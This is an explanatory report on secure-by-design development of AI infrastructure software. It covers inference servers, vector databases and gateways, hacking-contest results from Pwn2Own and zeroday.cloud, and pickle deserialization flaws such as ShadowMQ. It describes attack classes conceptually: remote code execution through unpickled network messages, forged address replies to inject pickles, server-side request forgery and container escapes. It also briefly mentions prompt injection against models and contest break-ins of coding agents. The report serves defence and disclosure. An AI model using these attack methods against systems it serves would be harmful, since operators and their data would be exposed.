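# Secure-by-design development of AI infrastructure software

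## What is AI infrastructure software, and what does "secure by design" mean?

AI infrastructure software stores, loads, runs or connects artificial intelligence models and their data. It is separate from the models themselves, which are files of weights, the numbers produced by training, and do nothing on their own. Inference servers such as vLLM and Ollama load a model into memory and feed it input. Vector databases such as Qdrant and Chroma store texts so that programs can search them by meaning. Model gateways pass requests to the right server, and container tools give packaged programs access to a machine's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large models run. "Secure by design" is the principle that the makers of such software should prevent foreseeable security flaws while designing it and take responsibility for the result.

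Most of these programs are only a few years old. For *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 AI infrastructure projects from GitHub. Of these, 124 date from 2023, 142 from 2024, 262 from 2025 and 148 from the first three months of 2026. Their collection is broad, with 373 projects that coordinate AI agents, 149 that serve models and 75 that handle data and its retrieval.

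### The path of one question

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers staff questions from its internal documents, and an employee asks how much parental leave she can take. Her browser sends the question to a gateway, a program that can be reached by people and machines the company does not control. The gateway therefore has to check who is asking, decrypt the traffic and reject requests that are too large or too frequent. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* for Dynamo, its platform for running models across many machines, assign these tasks to the gateway and make it the only entry point for outside clients. The gateway needs the private key for its encryption certificate and usually the credentials for the services behind it. Anyone who steals those credentials can use the services at the company's expense.

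The assistant's own code then sends the question to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This model also runs on an inference server. The server now receives only one short question, but it has already received every document in the collection, because the company had to convert each one before anyone could search it. An intruder who watched the server during that conversion would have read the whole collection. Intruders may also want the server's GPU time, even if they have no interest in the documents.

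The vector database then receives the question's embedding from the assistant's code, compares it with the stored embeddings and returns the nearest ones, usually with the text passages they represent. The archive itself is stored here, including any contracts and salary tables someone added, so an attacker would want to read it. Write access is also useful to an attacker, because changing the stored passages can change what the assistant tells the staff.

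The assistant's code now joins the passages and the question into one prompt and sends it to a second inference server, which runs the large language model. According to *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), such a server also allocates memory, decides which waiting requests to process together and fits the computation to the hardware. Of the five serving frameworks whose use the paper traced through open-source projects, vLLM was the most widely adopted. Much of the memory goes to the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model avoid recomputing text it has already processed. The cache grows with every request and limits how many requests the server can handle at once. An attacker who broke into this machine would find the model's weights (which may be the company's own and expensive to replace), the prompts of everyone using the assistant,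 and often the access tokens with which the server downloads models.

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, sometimes on different machines, and each GPU has its own worker process. The workers receive instructions and intermediate results from the main server process over internal channels. The employee never contacts them directly, but they hold nearly everything the server holds. When vLLM runs with Ray, a program for managing clusters of machines, it can copy all but a short list of the main process's environment variables to the workers, and operators often keep passwords and cloud keys in those variables. The internal messages are sensitive too. NVIDIA warns that raw notices about the contents of the KV cache can include token numbers, the codes for the word fragments that a model reads, and anyone with the matching tokenizer can turn these back into parts of the prompt.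 Dynamo's own notices contain hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints, instead of tokens, but an attacker can still test guesses against them.

Each of these programs usually runs inside a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs. All the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel. The publisher supplies the container, but the host machine gives it access to the GPU through a tool such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which Ollama requires for GPU use in a container. Attackers at this level aim to reach the host. If they break out of a container on a shared machine, they may also reach other users' prompts, weights and keys.

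### The vocabulary of attack and defence

There is a trust boundary on this path between the employee's browser and the gateway. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system, and where a program must check it. The gateway checks the employee's login, but a valid login doesn't show that the contents of the request are safe. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* for Triton, its older inference server, tells developers to treat values taken from a request as untrusted even after the caller has logged in. For instance, a prompt can contain the web address of an image, which vLLM will fetch. Unless the operator limits the permitted sites, a user can give an address inside the company's own network and make the server send a request to it. Every program on the path that acts on a value from outside therefore has its own trust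 boundary and must check that value.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, as when a Qdrant database requires an API key, a secret string sent with each request. Authorisation determines what that party may do. For example, a read-only Qdrant key lets its holder search the collections but not delete them. Qdrant's *Security & Access Control* also describes keys limited to single collections, so the leave assistant's key need not give access to the salary tables. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, warns that its API key protects only URL paths that start with certain prefixes. Other paths on the same server can work without a key, including one that runs the model and one that pauses all text generation, so the guide advises operators to put a separate proxy in front of the server and block whatever they do not need.

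Remote code execution means that an attacker runs their own instructions on someone else's machine over a network. It is usually the worst outcome, because the attacker gains access to whatever the program could reach. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, records a case in vLLM deployments that span several machines. A CVE label publicly identifies one known vulnerability, so vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they mean the same flaw.

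The entry also carries a CVSS score of 8.0. CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10 using fixed criteria: whether the attacker can reach the target from a distant network or only an adjacent one, whether the attack needs an account, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. This flaw does full damage to all three, but the attacker needs access to an adjacent network and some privileges. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) gives a score of 7.5 to a vLLM socket that was open on every network interface. That score counts only loss of service, but the attack needs no account and works from any network that can reach the machine. Two very different flaws can therefore score within half a point of each other, and neither score accounts for what a particular customer keeps on the server.

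### CISA's three principles

The phrase "secure by design" gets much of its current meaning from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which launched a campaign by that name in April 2023. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, compared the software industry to car making before seat belts, when people blamed drivers for deaths that better cars would have prevented. In October 2023, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries published a longer edition of their joint guide, *Overview*. The guide explicitly covers makers of AI software, a point CISA (2023) stressed when announcing it.

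The guide asks for products built so that they "reasonably" protect against intruders gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The word "reasonably" matters because the agencies expect such products to still have vulnerabilities. In Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025), Kirk Lawrence, who managed the programme at CISA, likened the principles to locking the front door of a house. The agencies argue that a fairly small set of root causes lies behind a large set of flaws, so a vendor who removes one cause prevents many flaws.

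That broadly holds for AI infrastructure software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted 295 GitHub security advisories on packages for language models by type of weakness and found familiar types, with no implementation weakness unique to language models. Injection flaws, in which a program treats an outsider's text as a command, formed the largest group. But the advisories were spread over 99 categories, the most common of which appeared only 24 times, so the "small set" of causes appears only when related categories are grouped. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern among 232 flaws with published details. Four types of flaw that recur across projects, including unsafe model loading and requests that exhaust a server's resources, accounted for 49 of them, about a fifth.

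CISA's first principle is that vendors take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, which means judging a vendor by whether its customers suffer break-ins rather than by how much it spends on security. The agencies criticize vendors who fix one flaw but leave the same mistake elsewhere in the code. For example, Dong and colleagues report more than 17 variants of SQL injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command, across the database modules of LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to documents. A vendor could repair these one at a time, but sending every module's queries through a single library that keeps commands and outside text apart would remove the whole vulnerability class and also protect modules added later.

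Vendors of AI infrastructure software often describe responsibility for security differently from CISA. NVIDIA states that the security of a system based on Triton is ultimately "the responsibility of the developer building and deploying that solution". CISA says the burden should not fall "solely" on the customer. The two statements are compatible, but a vendor that took CISA's seriously would ask which of the developer's tasks it could do once for everyone.

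The second principle is transparency and accountability. Vendors should publish vulnerability records (CVEs) that name the root cause, and threat models, which are written accounts of what a product protects and from whom. The agencies warn against treating a high number of CVEs as a bad mark, because vendors who search harder find more. That warning applies to AI infrastructure, where the 251 disclosed flaws collected by Dong and colleagues all belong to 18 projects. A project with no CVEs may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it. Several vendors are open about their products' weaknesses. For example, vLLM's developers state that traffic between machines in a vLLM deployment is "insecure by default". Disclosing this is good practice under the second principle, although the default itself falls short of the first.

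Leadership from the top, the third principle, rests on the fact that senior executives decide whether a release waits for a security fix, and whether engineers earn promotion for safe code or only for new features. It suits NVIDIA better than a volunteer project that has no executives. For open-source components, the agencies ask the companies that build products on them to vet the code, contribute improvements and help sustain its upkeep. (CISA also turned its programme into a voluntary pledge with seven goals.)

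### One setting, treated three ways

The agencies treat secure by default as one form of secure by design. A product is secure by default if it is safe as installed, before the customer changes any settings. CISA's *Secure by Design* adds that protections such as logging and multi-factor login should cost nothing extra. Both ideas contrast with the industry's older habit of patching, in which the vendor fixes flaws found in products already in use and each customer has to install the fix.

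The network address on which a server listens shows how the three differ. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. One that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them through all of the machine's network interfaces, including any that face the internet. Ollama uses 127.0.0.1 unless the user changes one variable. By default, a self-hosted Qdrant database listens on every interface and requires no key, whereas the company's cloud service has keys enabled. Qdrant prints a warning directly below the quick-start command that launches the open version. The command-line tool for Roboflow's computer-vision inference server sets the address to 127.0.0.1 on ordinary machines, but makes the server listen on every interface on NVIDIA's small Jetson computers.

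If a vendor only patches, the open address stays until somebody reports it as a flaw, and it remains open at every customer who misses the update. Shipping with 127.0.0.1, as Ollama does, protects people who never read the manual, but only until someone changes the address. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that this takes "only a single configuration change", and customers have good reasons to make it. In the leave assistant, for example, the database and the code that queries it may well run on different machines.

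Secure by design also covers what happens when an operator changes the default address. For example, the program could refuse to listen on a wider address until the operator has set a key. The address setting must also apply to every connection the program opens. vLLM lets operators give a private address for the channel that moves KV cache data between machines, and the documented default is 127.0.0.1, which is as restrictive as Ollama's. But according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the underlying PyTorch library listened on all interfaces regardless of the address the operator gave. No default could have prevented this, because the fault lay in how vLLM and PyTorch worked together.

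Vendors can tighten a default without breaking their customers' systems if they plan the change. In version 1.18.0, the machines in a Qdrant cluster began attaching a key to the messages they send one another. In version 1.20.0, the receiving machines began checking that key by default, and by then most clusters were already sending it. But the check has no effect unless the operator has set a key, which Qdrant doesn't require by default.

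The joint guide suggests roughly measuring a vendor's progress by the length of its hardening guide, which lists the steps customers must take to make a product safe. The agencies want these lists to shrink and eventually be replaced by "loosening guides", which start from a safe product and explain the risk of relaxing each protection. vLLM's *Security* is about four times as long as an earlier version, which counts as a step backward by this measure, though the comparison is a little unfair because some of the new entries cover features that are off until an operator enables them, such as plugins that add web paths to the server. Those entries already work as a loosening guide. The entries on unprotected paths and on traffic between machines still describe steps customers must take to make the product safe.

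### Why this software is a hard case

Much of the trouble arises because the code was first written for research. PyTorch, the library on which vLLM and many other AI programs rest, has no authorisation in its channels between machines "for performance reasons"; it sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. That was reasonable in a research cluster behind a firewall, where every user may run code on every machine anyway, since checks take time and idle GPUs are expensive. The same code now serves the public. It also changes constantly, so a security review soon goes out of date. Of the 688 projects that Dong and colleagues collected, 428 had received their latest update in March 2026, the last month of their count. Python is the main language in 356 of the projects, but the parts that need speed are often in C++ or GPU code, where a programmer can make memory errors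 that Python rules out, so a reviewer has to know the characteristic mistakes of each. People also download models as if they were only data, although some can carry code. Certain Triton backends, the components that run particular kinds of model, execute code from the model folder with all the access that the process has to files, credentials and the network, and NVIDIA provides no sandbox to contain it.

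## What have hacking contests found?

Hacking contests pay researchers to break into named products in front of judges. They show more convincingly than most advisories that a flaw can do real damage, because an entry wins money only if the researcher's own code runs on the target. The best-known contest, Pwn2Own, began in Vancouver in 2007. Its organiser is the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys newly found flaws and reports them to vendors. ZDI first included AI infrastructure software at its Berlin contest in May 2025, where contestants broke into four of the six products offered as targets.

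### How Pwn2Own works

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) announces the targets and prizes two to three months ahead. Contestants use that time to write an exploit, a program that takes control of the target through one or more flaws. A random draw sets the order of attempts at the contest. Under the 2025 rules, each contestant had three tries of up to ten minutes each, all within half an hour. The exploit had to start from a single command and finish without further help from the contestant or anyone using the target. It also had to carry out instructions of the contestant's choosing, so crashing a server or copying its data was not enough. Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, told entrants in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* (2025) that this requirement also applied to prompt injection, in which hostile text leads a model to disobey its operator.

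The targets ran in their default configurations unless ZDI judged another setup to be normal use. If a product had a login, the exploit had to work without logging in or bypass the login. Most attacks on AI targets came over the network from the contestant's laptop. For NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the attack began inside a container and had to reach the host machine.

A winner gives ZDI the working exploit and a paper explaining every flaw it uses. ZDI passes both privately to the vendor, which has 90 days to publish a fix before ZDI releases the details.

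The rules also require flaws that neither the vendor nor ZDI has seen before. When an exploit works but depends on a known flaw, ZDI records a "collision" and usually pays a reduced prize. A flaw may be known because the vendor found it, someone else reported it, or an earlier contestant used it on stage.

### Berlin 2025

ZDI offered $40,000 for hacking Redis, an in-memory database that can also search embeddings. It offered $30,000 each for Triton, the Container Toolkit and pgvector, which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, and $20,000 each for Chroma and Ollama. Childs (2025) recorded the results day by day in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*.

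Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team made the first AI attempt in the contest's history, against Triton. The exploit worked, but NVIDIA already knew of the flaw and had not yet fixed it, so Kheirkhah received $15,000 for a collision. A team from the cloud security company Wiz then ran out of time on its Triton exploit. Kheirkhah next broke into Chroma for $20,000, the first full win in the AI category. Later that day, Viettel Cyber Security attacked Triton with another flaw NVIDIA knew about and also received $15,000.

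The second day began with FuzzingLabs, a security company in Paris, also earning $15,000 for a working Triton exploit that used a known flaw. Wiz then won $40,000 for exploiting Redis through a use-after-free, a memory error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Qrious Secure earned $30,000 for the only full win against Triton, which Childs reported used a chain of four flaws. On the last day, Wiz earned $30,000 for escaping from a container through a flaw in the Container Toolkit. FPT NightWolf earned $15,000 for a fourth Triton collision, and STAR Labs, a Singapore firm, failed to get its Triton exploit working in time. Nobody attempted Ollama or pgvector.

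ZDI paid $1,078,750 across all categories and bought 28 zero-days, seven of them in AI software according to Childs. If ZDI left out collisions, that count matches the four bugs in Qrious Secure's chain plus one each in Redis, the Container Toolkit and Chroma.

*Breaking AI Inference Systems*, a talk by FuzzingLabs managers Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, lists the same ten attempts and gives a success rate of 80%. That figure combines four full wins with four collisions, in which the exploit worked but the vendor already knew about the flaw. Counting only flaws that were new to the vendor, the rate is 40% overall and one in seven for Triton. For customers, though, collisions matter too, because five of the seven Triton exploits worked on the version they could install at the time, and NVIDIA's private knowledge of a flaw did not protect them.

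Trend Micro's German-language summary, *Pwn2Own Berlin*, counts twelve AI attempts instead of ten. Both extra attempts are on Triton, for which it counts nine attempts and eight successes. The official schedule that Childs (2025) published in *Pwn2Own Berlin* on the eve of the contest has only seven Triton entries, and the daily results cover the same seven, five of them successful. Ten is almost certainly the right count, because prizes for the ten listed attempts add up to exactly $180,000, which is Trend Micro's own total for AI targets, and three more successes would have had to go unpaid.

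### What the collisions imply

All four 2025 collisions were on Triton because NVIDIA had prepared for the contest. When ZDI named Triton and the Container Toolkit as targets, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to audit both, and according to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, the engineers found more than 20 flaws before the contest. Trend Micro also reports that the vendor's review had found many of the flaws that contestants later used, but that fixes were not yet out. NVIDIA published 17 CVEs in August 2025 and five more in September. One of those five covered the flaw FuzzingLabs had used, in which Triton built a system command from an unchecked model name.

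The audit matters for secure by design because it shows that NVIDIA could have found many of the flaws before outsiders arrived with exploits. Four people found more than 20 flaws in under three months, and NVIDIA could have run the same audit earlier, without a contest to prompt it. Collisions should also concern customers, because a flaw that two groups found independently is probably not very hard to find, and an attacker who would never report it may have found it too.

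The overlap between the two searches also allows a rough estimate of how many flaws there were in total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If nearly all the fish in the second catch carry marks, the lake probably holds few others. Written as a formula, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second and m the number of marked fish in the second. Here NVIDIA's audit is the first catch. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz give a single total for the two products, so n₁ is 20. The contestants' exploits are the second catch. If each collision involved a different flaw, contestants used nine: four that NVIDIA knew, four in Qrious Secure's chain and one in the Container Toolkit. With m equal to 4, the estimate is 20 × 9 ÷ 4, or 45 flaws. NVIDIA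 and the contestants had found 25 between them, which would leave 20 that neither had found.

This is only an illustration, since the numbers are tiny and one is a guess. Childs did not identify the flaw behind each collision. If all four teams had used the same flaw, contestants would have used six flaws in total, NVIDIA would have known about only one, and the estimate would rise to 120.

Even 45 is probably too low. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the two searches were independent. But some flaws are much easier to find than others, and both groups will tend to find those. NVIDIA's engineers were also preparing for the contest, so they had good reason to look where the contestants would. Both effects increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. The audit's total of "20+" is also a minimum.

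### zeroday.cloud

Wiz held its own contest, zeroday.cloud, in London in December 2025, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud as partners. Kovacs, in *$320,000 Paid Out at Zeroday.Cloud for Open Source Software Exploits*, puts the prize pool at $4.5 million. Contestants won $320,000 of it, although Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 11 successes in 13 attempts.

None of the successes came in the AI category. Wiz's *Introducing zeroday.cloud* lists that category's targets as vLLM, Ollama and the Container Toolkit. Bohdan Ivanenko ran out of time on vLLM, a team called Bugz Bunnies ran out of time on Ollama, and nobody attempted the toolkit. Two failures under a time limit are weak evidence that the software is secure. Bugz Bunnies was a capable team, since it broke into PostgreSQL and Grafana, a monitoring program, at the same event. Wiz reported that one of the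 two failed exploits would have exposed companies' private models, datasets and prompts.

The database results also matter for AI systems. All five entrants who attacked Redis succeeded, as did all three who attacked PostgreSQL. Pwn2Own had treated Redis as an AI target in May. Nobody had attempted pgvector in Berlin, but it runs inside PostgreSQL, so a customer who keeps embeddings in pgvector depends on the security of both.

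### Berlin 2026

ZDI split its AI category into four for the May 2026 contest: databases, coding agents, local inference and NVIDIA products. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) counts 13 possible AI targets, of which contestants attempted ten. Judging by the list in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026), the three they did not attempt were pgvector, llama.cpp (which runs models on ordinary computers) and NVIDIA's Dynamo. Triton was no longer on the list. Across all categories, contestants found 47 zero-days and won $1,298,250, according to Childs.

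Three of the ten were coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), and contestants broke into all of them, in some cases with known flaws. The other seven were infrastructure, including three newcomers besides Oracle's database: LM Studio, a desktop program for running models; LiteLLM, a model gateway; and Megatron Bridge, which converts models between Hugging Face's format and NVIDIA's. The table combines the first-day results from Childs (2026), *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, with the second-day results, which Childs also published.

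| Target | Results | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma | One win, with two flaws | $20,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | One failure | $0 |
| Ollama | One partial collision: two flaws, one already known | $28,000 |
| LM Studio | Two wins, one of them with five flaws; one entry withdrawn | $60,000 |
| LiteLLM | One win, with three flaws; one partial and one full collision | $65,750 |
| Megatron Bridge | Three wins; one collision | $42,500 |
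| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Two wins; one failure | $75,000 |

Thirteen of these 15 attempts worked, and nine of the 13 used only new flaws. Collisions were therefore less common than in 2025, but the targets had changed, so this doesn't mean vendors had searched less. Some collisions were between contestants. For instance, Childs attributes both the partial collision on LiteLLM and the collision on Ollama to earlier attempts. However, the schedule Childs published contains no other Ollama entry, and Trend Micro describes the Ollama flaw as already known but not patched.

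Trend Micro's longer report on the contest wrongly lists Oracle's database among the products that were successfully hacked. Childs recorded the only attempt to hack it as a failure, and so did the other Trend Micro article.

The same longer report, by Trend Micro, says every AI product was hacked because it accepted input from an outside tool or protocol without checking it. Several results fit this explanation, but "every" is too strong. Megatron Bridge was hacked once because its list of permitted items was too broad, and again because it accepted a file path that led outside the intended folder. The winning chains against LiteLLM and LM Studio both included a flaw that made the server send requests on an attacker's behalf. However, the two flaws in Chroma were an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, and a race condition, in which the outcome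 depends on which of two operations finishes first. One of the wins against the Container Toolkit used a use-after-free. Missing checks at a trust boundary may have helped an attacker reach these flaws, but the labels describe different mistakes, and the report's writers did not attend every disclosure session.

The LiteLLM results are also limited evidence of what strangers on the internet could do. ZDI gave each contestant an ordinary user's key, according to *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (flex0geek, 2026), an account by a researcher who had prepared an entry. The three successful teams therefore showed what someone with a valid low-level login could do, which still matters to a company whose whole staff has such keys.

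Much more technical detail is public for the 2025 flaws than for the 2026 ones. The Redis and Container Toolkit flaws have CVE numbers and technical accounts by Wiz, which found them, though the Chroma flaw was still unexplained when Ventuzelo and Benazzouz gave their talk. The 90-day period for the 2026 flaws ended in mid-August, but the posts listed on the Zero Day Initiative's blog from mid-September to mid-November include no technical account of an AI flaw from Berlin. The closest post covers container escapes through Docker Model Runner, which was not a contest target. For most of the 2026 results, the public information is a product name, a prize and a short label for the flaw. LiteLLM is an exception, because researchers whose entries never reached the stage have published their own work on it.

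### What the contests leave out

ZDI's rules exclude some of the most serious ways to attack this software. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) rules out two kinds of attack on Megatron Bridge. The first uses pickle, Python's built-in object format, which can run code while a program reads it. The second needs the `trust_remote_code` setting, which lets a downloaded model bring its own code. flex0geek had prepared an entry against Dynamo, but withdrew it on 2 May after ZDI explained that such attacks belonged to the "developer role, not end user role". This distinction is partly reasonable, since a developer who turns on a setting that runs a model's code has agreed to run it, but attackers can still use these methods.

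The default-configuration rule has a similar effect. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes a way into LiteLLM that needed no login. It depended on an optional setting that lets requests through when the database is unavailable, and ZDI would not allow that setting. Customers can therefore learn about the product as shipped from a contest, but little about what happens once they change its settings. A winning exploit must also run code, so a flaw that only leaks secrets earns nothing by itself. For example, before the 2025 contest FuzzingLabs had found that Ollama could send a user's access token to the wrong server, and someone could use that token to reach private models.

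How often a vendor updates its product also affects which flaws contestants demonstrate. Four weeks before the 2025 contest, FuzzingLabs found a memory error in the way Ollama loaded model files. Two weeks later, with the exploit nearly finished, a large rewrite of Ollama's code removed the flaw. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz call this a silent patch, though a rewrite can also remove a flaw that no developer has noticed. Trend Micro says that frequently updated products are a poor choice for contestants, who may spend weeks on an exploit that then fails on the latest version. Frequent updates do remove some flaws, but they can also make a product look safer in a contest than it is, because they discourage people from looking for flaws.

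LiteLLM was an extreme case. STAR Labs tracked seven releases between 17 March and 8 May 2026, four to 14 days apart, and built attacks on four versions in turn as fixes and contest rulings invalidated the earlier ones. The maintainers had fixed the flaw behind the fourth attack by the time of the contest. But ZDI used a release without this fix, and after the contest STAR Labs got the attack working on that version by changing its later steps. STAR Labs attacked other products at the Berlin contest that year, but ZDI had not registered its LiteLLM entry. STAR Labs suspects that the maintainers were deliberately hardening LiteLLM ahead of Pwn2Own. If so, the contest led to security improvements before it started, which its results don't record.

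Prizes also influence which targets teams choose, but other factors matter too. Triton and pgvector each carried a $30,000 prize in 2025, yet seven teams chose Triton and none chose pgvector. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say that FuzzingLabs preferred products that exposed a lot of code to outsiders and were easy to run on its own machines, and that it favored Ollama partly because it already knew the codebase. The draw for the order of attempts also matters, because later winners on the same target earn less. In 2026 the first winner on LM Studio received $40,000 and the second $20,000. Researchers with the skill to attack any product can earn far more from other targets. A single exploit of VMware's ESXi, which runs many virtual machines on one server, won $200,000 that year.

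Some researchers with working exploits never get to demonstrate them, for reasons unrelated to the software. The 2026 contest ran out of places for the first time in its history, and Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that some rejected entrants published the flaws they had found in protest. flex0geek had a LiteLLM exploit that had worked 120 times in a row on the version first announced for the contest. Another researcher then published one of the three flaws it used, the maintainers fixed the other two without announcing it, and flex0geek's visa for Germany did not arrive in time.

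For these reasons, a lack of attempts on a product is not evidence that it is secure. Nobody attempted Ollama in Berlin in 2025, but FuzzingLabs had found seven flaws in it during the preceding autumn and winter, and a team called Out Of Bounds broke into it on stage a year later. Nobody attempted Dynamo in 2026, although flex0geek had reproducible attacks on it, which were reported privately to NVIDIA instead.

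## Why do inference servers run code sent over the network?

Since 2024, researchers have reported pickle as a cause of remote code execution in at least 11 AI infrastructure programs, and ZDI barred pickle attacks on Megatron Bridge from its 2026 contest. In most of the 11 or more programs, an attacker can run code without a harmful model file by sending a message to a port meant for the server's own processes. The server runs any code that the message specifies, which is an unintended side effect of how the developers let the parts of a server exchange data.

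### How the parts of a split model exchange data

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split across several GPUs, each with its own worker process. The main process sends the workers instructions many times a second. Each instruction is an object in the main process's memory, which the workers cannot read, so the main process has to turn the object into bytes (serialization) and each worker has to turn the bytes back into an object (deserialization). vLLM's message queue sends the bytes through a shared-memory buffer to workers on the same machine and over the network to workers on other machines.

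Newer features need more channels. A model first processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill mainly needs computing speed and decode mainly needs fast memory, so some operators run them on separate machines (disaggregated serving). These machines must send the cache over the network and exchange notices about which parts of it they can free. Other features pass images through a separate encoder or spread one model over many GPUs. Many of the flaws described below are in such features, so they don't affect someone who serves text from a single machine.

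Most of these programs communicate using ZeroMQ, a library that delivers whole messages between sockets, the endpoints of a connection. The programmer chooses a pattern, such as one publisher with many subscribers, and ZeroMQ handles queues and lost connections. It does not check who is at the other end unless the programmer turns on its authentication. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and deserializes it with pickle in one call.

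Developers had good reasons to use pickle. It handles almost any Python object without a written description of the object's fields, which saves work in a codebase that changes every week. It can also be fast. For example, Nick Hill's change to vLLM uses a pickle feature that avoids copying large blocks of data into the message.

### What happens when a program reads a pickle

JSON, the text format that most web services use, can represent little besides numbers, text and lists, so a program that reads JSON gets only data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that a pickle also stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and that Python carries them out during deserialization. To rebuild a date, for example, Python looks up the date type named in the pickle and calls it with the values stored there. This lets pickle rebuild objects of types that its developers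 had never heard of.

These calls aren't limited to functions that build objects. As the cloud security company Orca Security points out, the instructions can name any function Python can call, including one that passes a command to the operating system. If an attacker sends the server such a pickle, Python runs the command with all the access the server has. Nothing in the bytes marks a pickle as harmless or harmful.

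Checking an object after deserializing it is too late, as a flaw in LMDeploy shows. LMDeploy is a toolkit for compressing and serving models. In its disaggregated mode, one machine notifies another that it can free part of the KV cache. The receiving code called `recv_pyobj` to deserialize the message, then acted on the result only if it was a request to free cache. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, that check ran only after deserialization, when Python had already called any function named in the message. The mistake is easy to miss in a code review because the line that receives the message declares the expected type and the next line tests for it.

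LMDeploy also let a web request set the address it connected to for messages, and the server accepted such requests without a key unless the operator had set one. An attacker could therefore supply the address of their own machine, and the server would connect to it and read a pickle from it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections to internal ports would not have stopped this, because the server opened the connection. The flaw, CVE-2026-76850, has a CVSS score of 9.3 and affects only deployments that use disaggregated serving.

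### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells attack-detection software, found that Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models, used `recv_pyobj`, which unpickles the data it receives, on a socket open to the network without authentication. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that raters disagreed about the flaw's severity, giving it CVSS scores of 6.3 and 9.3.

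Oligo then looked for the same combination in other inference servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. vLLM's flaw (CVE-2025-30165) became public in May 2025, as did one in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models on its GPUs. Modular patched its Max Server in June. Oligo also found the pattern in SGLang, a widely used open-source inference server, and in Sarathi-Serve, a research system from Microsoft. When Oligo published its account in November 2025, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Sarathi-Serve had none.

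In vLLM, workers on the other machines subscribe to messages from the main machine and unpickle them, so an attacker who controls the main machine can take over all the rest. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a way to attack the workers without breaking into the main machine. On a local network, machines ask one another which hardware address belongs to which IP address. An attacker who sends false answers can divert a worker's connection to their own machine and send it a malicious pickle.

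Oligo argues that the flaw spread because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang, which is good evidence that the flaw spread by copying among these three projects. Oligo first noticed the problem in Llama Stack, but its account identifies no copied file that links Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM to the rest, so it doesn't support The Hacker News's claim that the Llama Stack flaw was the root cause of the others. Separate teams can make the same mistake when they use a convenient function whose documentation doesn't warn of the danger. When developers have copied a file, whoever repairs the original can alert the projects that copied it, but preventing independent mistakes calls for a change to the library the teams share.

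AITER, AMD's library of fast GPU routines, is probably a later case of copying. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-49121 (GCVE-0-2026-49121)* (2026) places AITER's flaw in the `MessageQueue` class of a file called `shm_broadcast.py`, and mentions a field called `remote_subscribe_addr`. vLLM has a file with the same name that contains the same class and field. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-49121* lists AITER as a component of the vLLM containers that the company ships for AMD GPUs, so customers who run them probably have two versions of the same queue, with different maintainers and release dates.

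Oligo also searched the internet for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of open sockets. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the opening bytes don't show whether a program reads pickles. The search shows that operators expose these channels by accident, but it gives no useful estimate of how many inference servers an attacker could take over.

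### What each repair leaves open

Meta's switch to JSON removes the cause, because a JSON reader can't call a function that the sender names. LMDeploy made the same change in version 0.16.0, released on 19 August 2026. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide for operators from HOL, the new code also checks every message against a fixed list of fields, then logs and skips any that don't match. The new code still doesn't verify who sent the message. A stranger who can reach the channel can no longer run code, but could send a well-formed request to free cache that the server still needs. lucrbvi (2026), who proposed replacing pickle with JSON in the inference server LightLLM, recommended adding authentication for the same reason.

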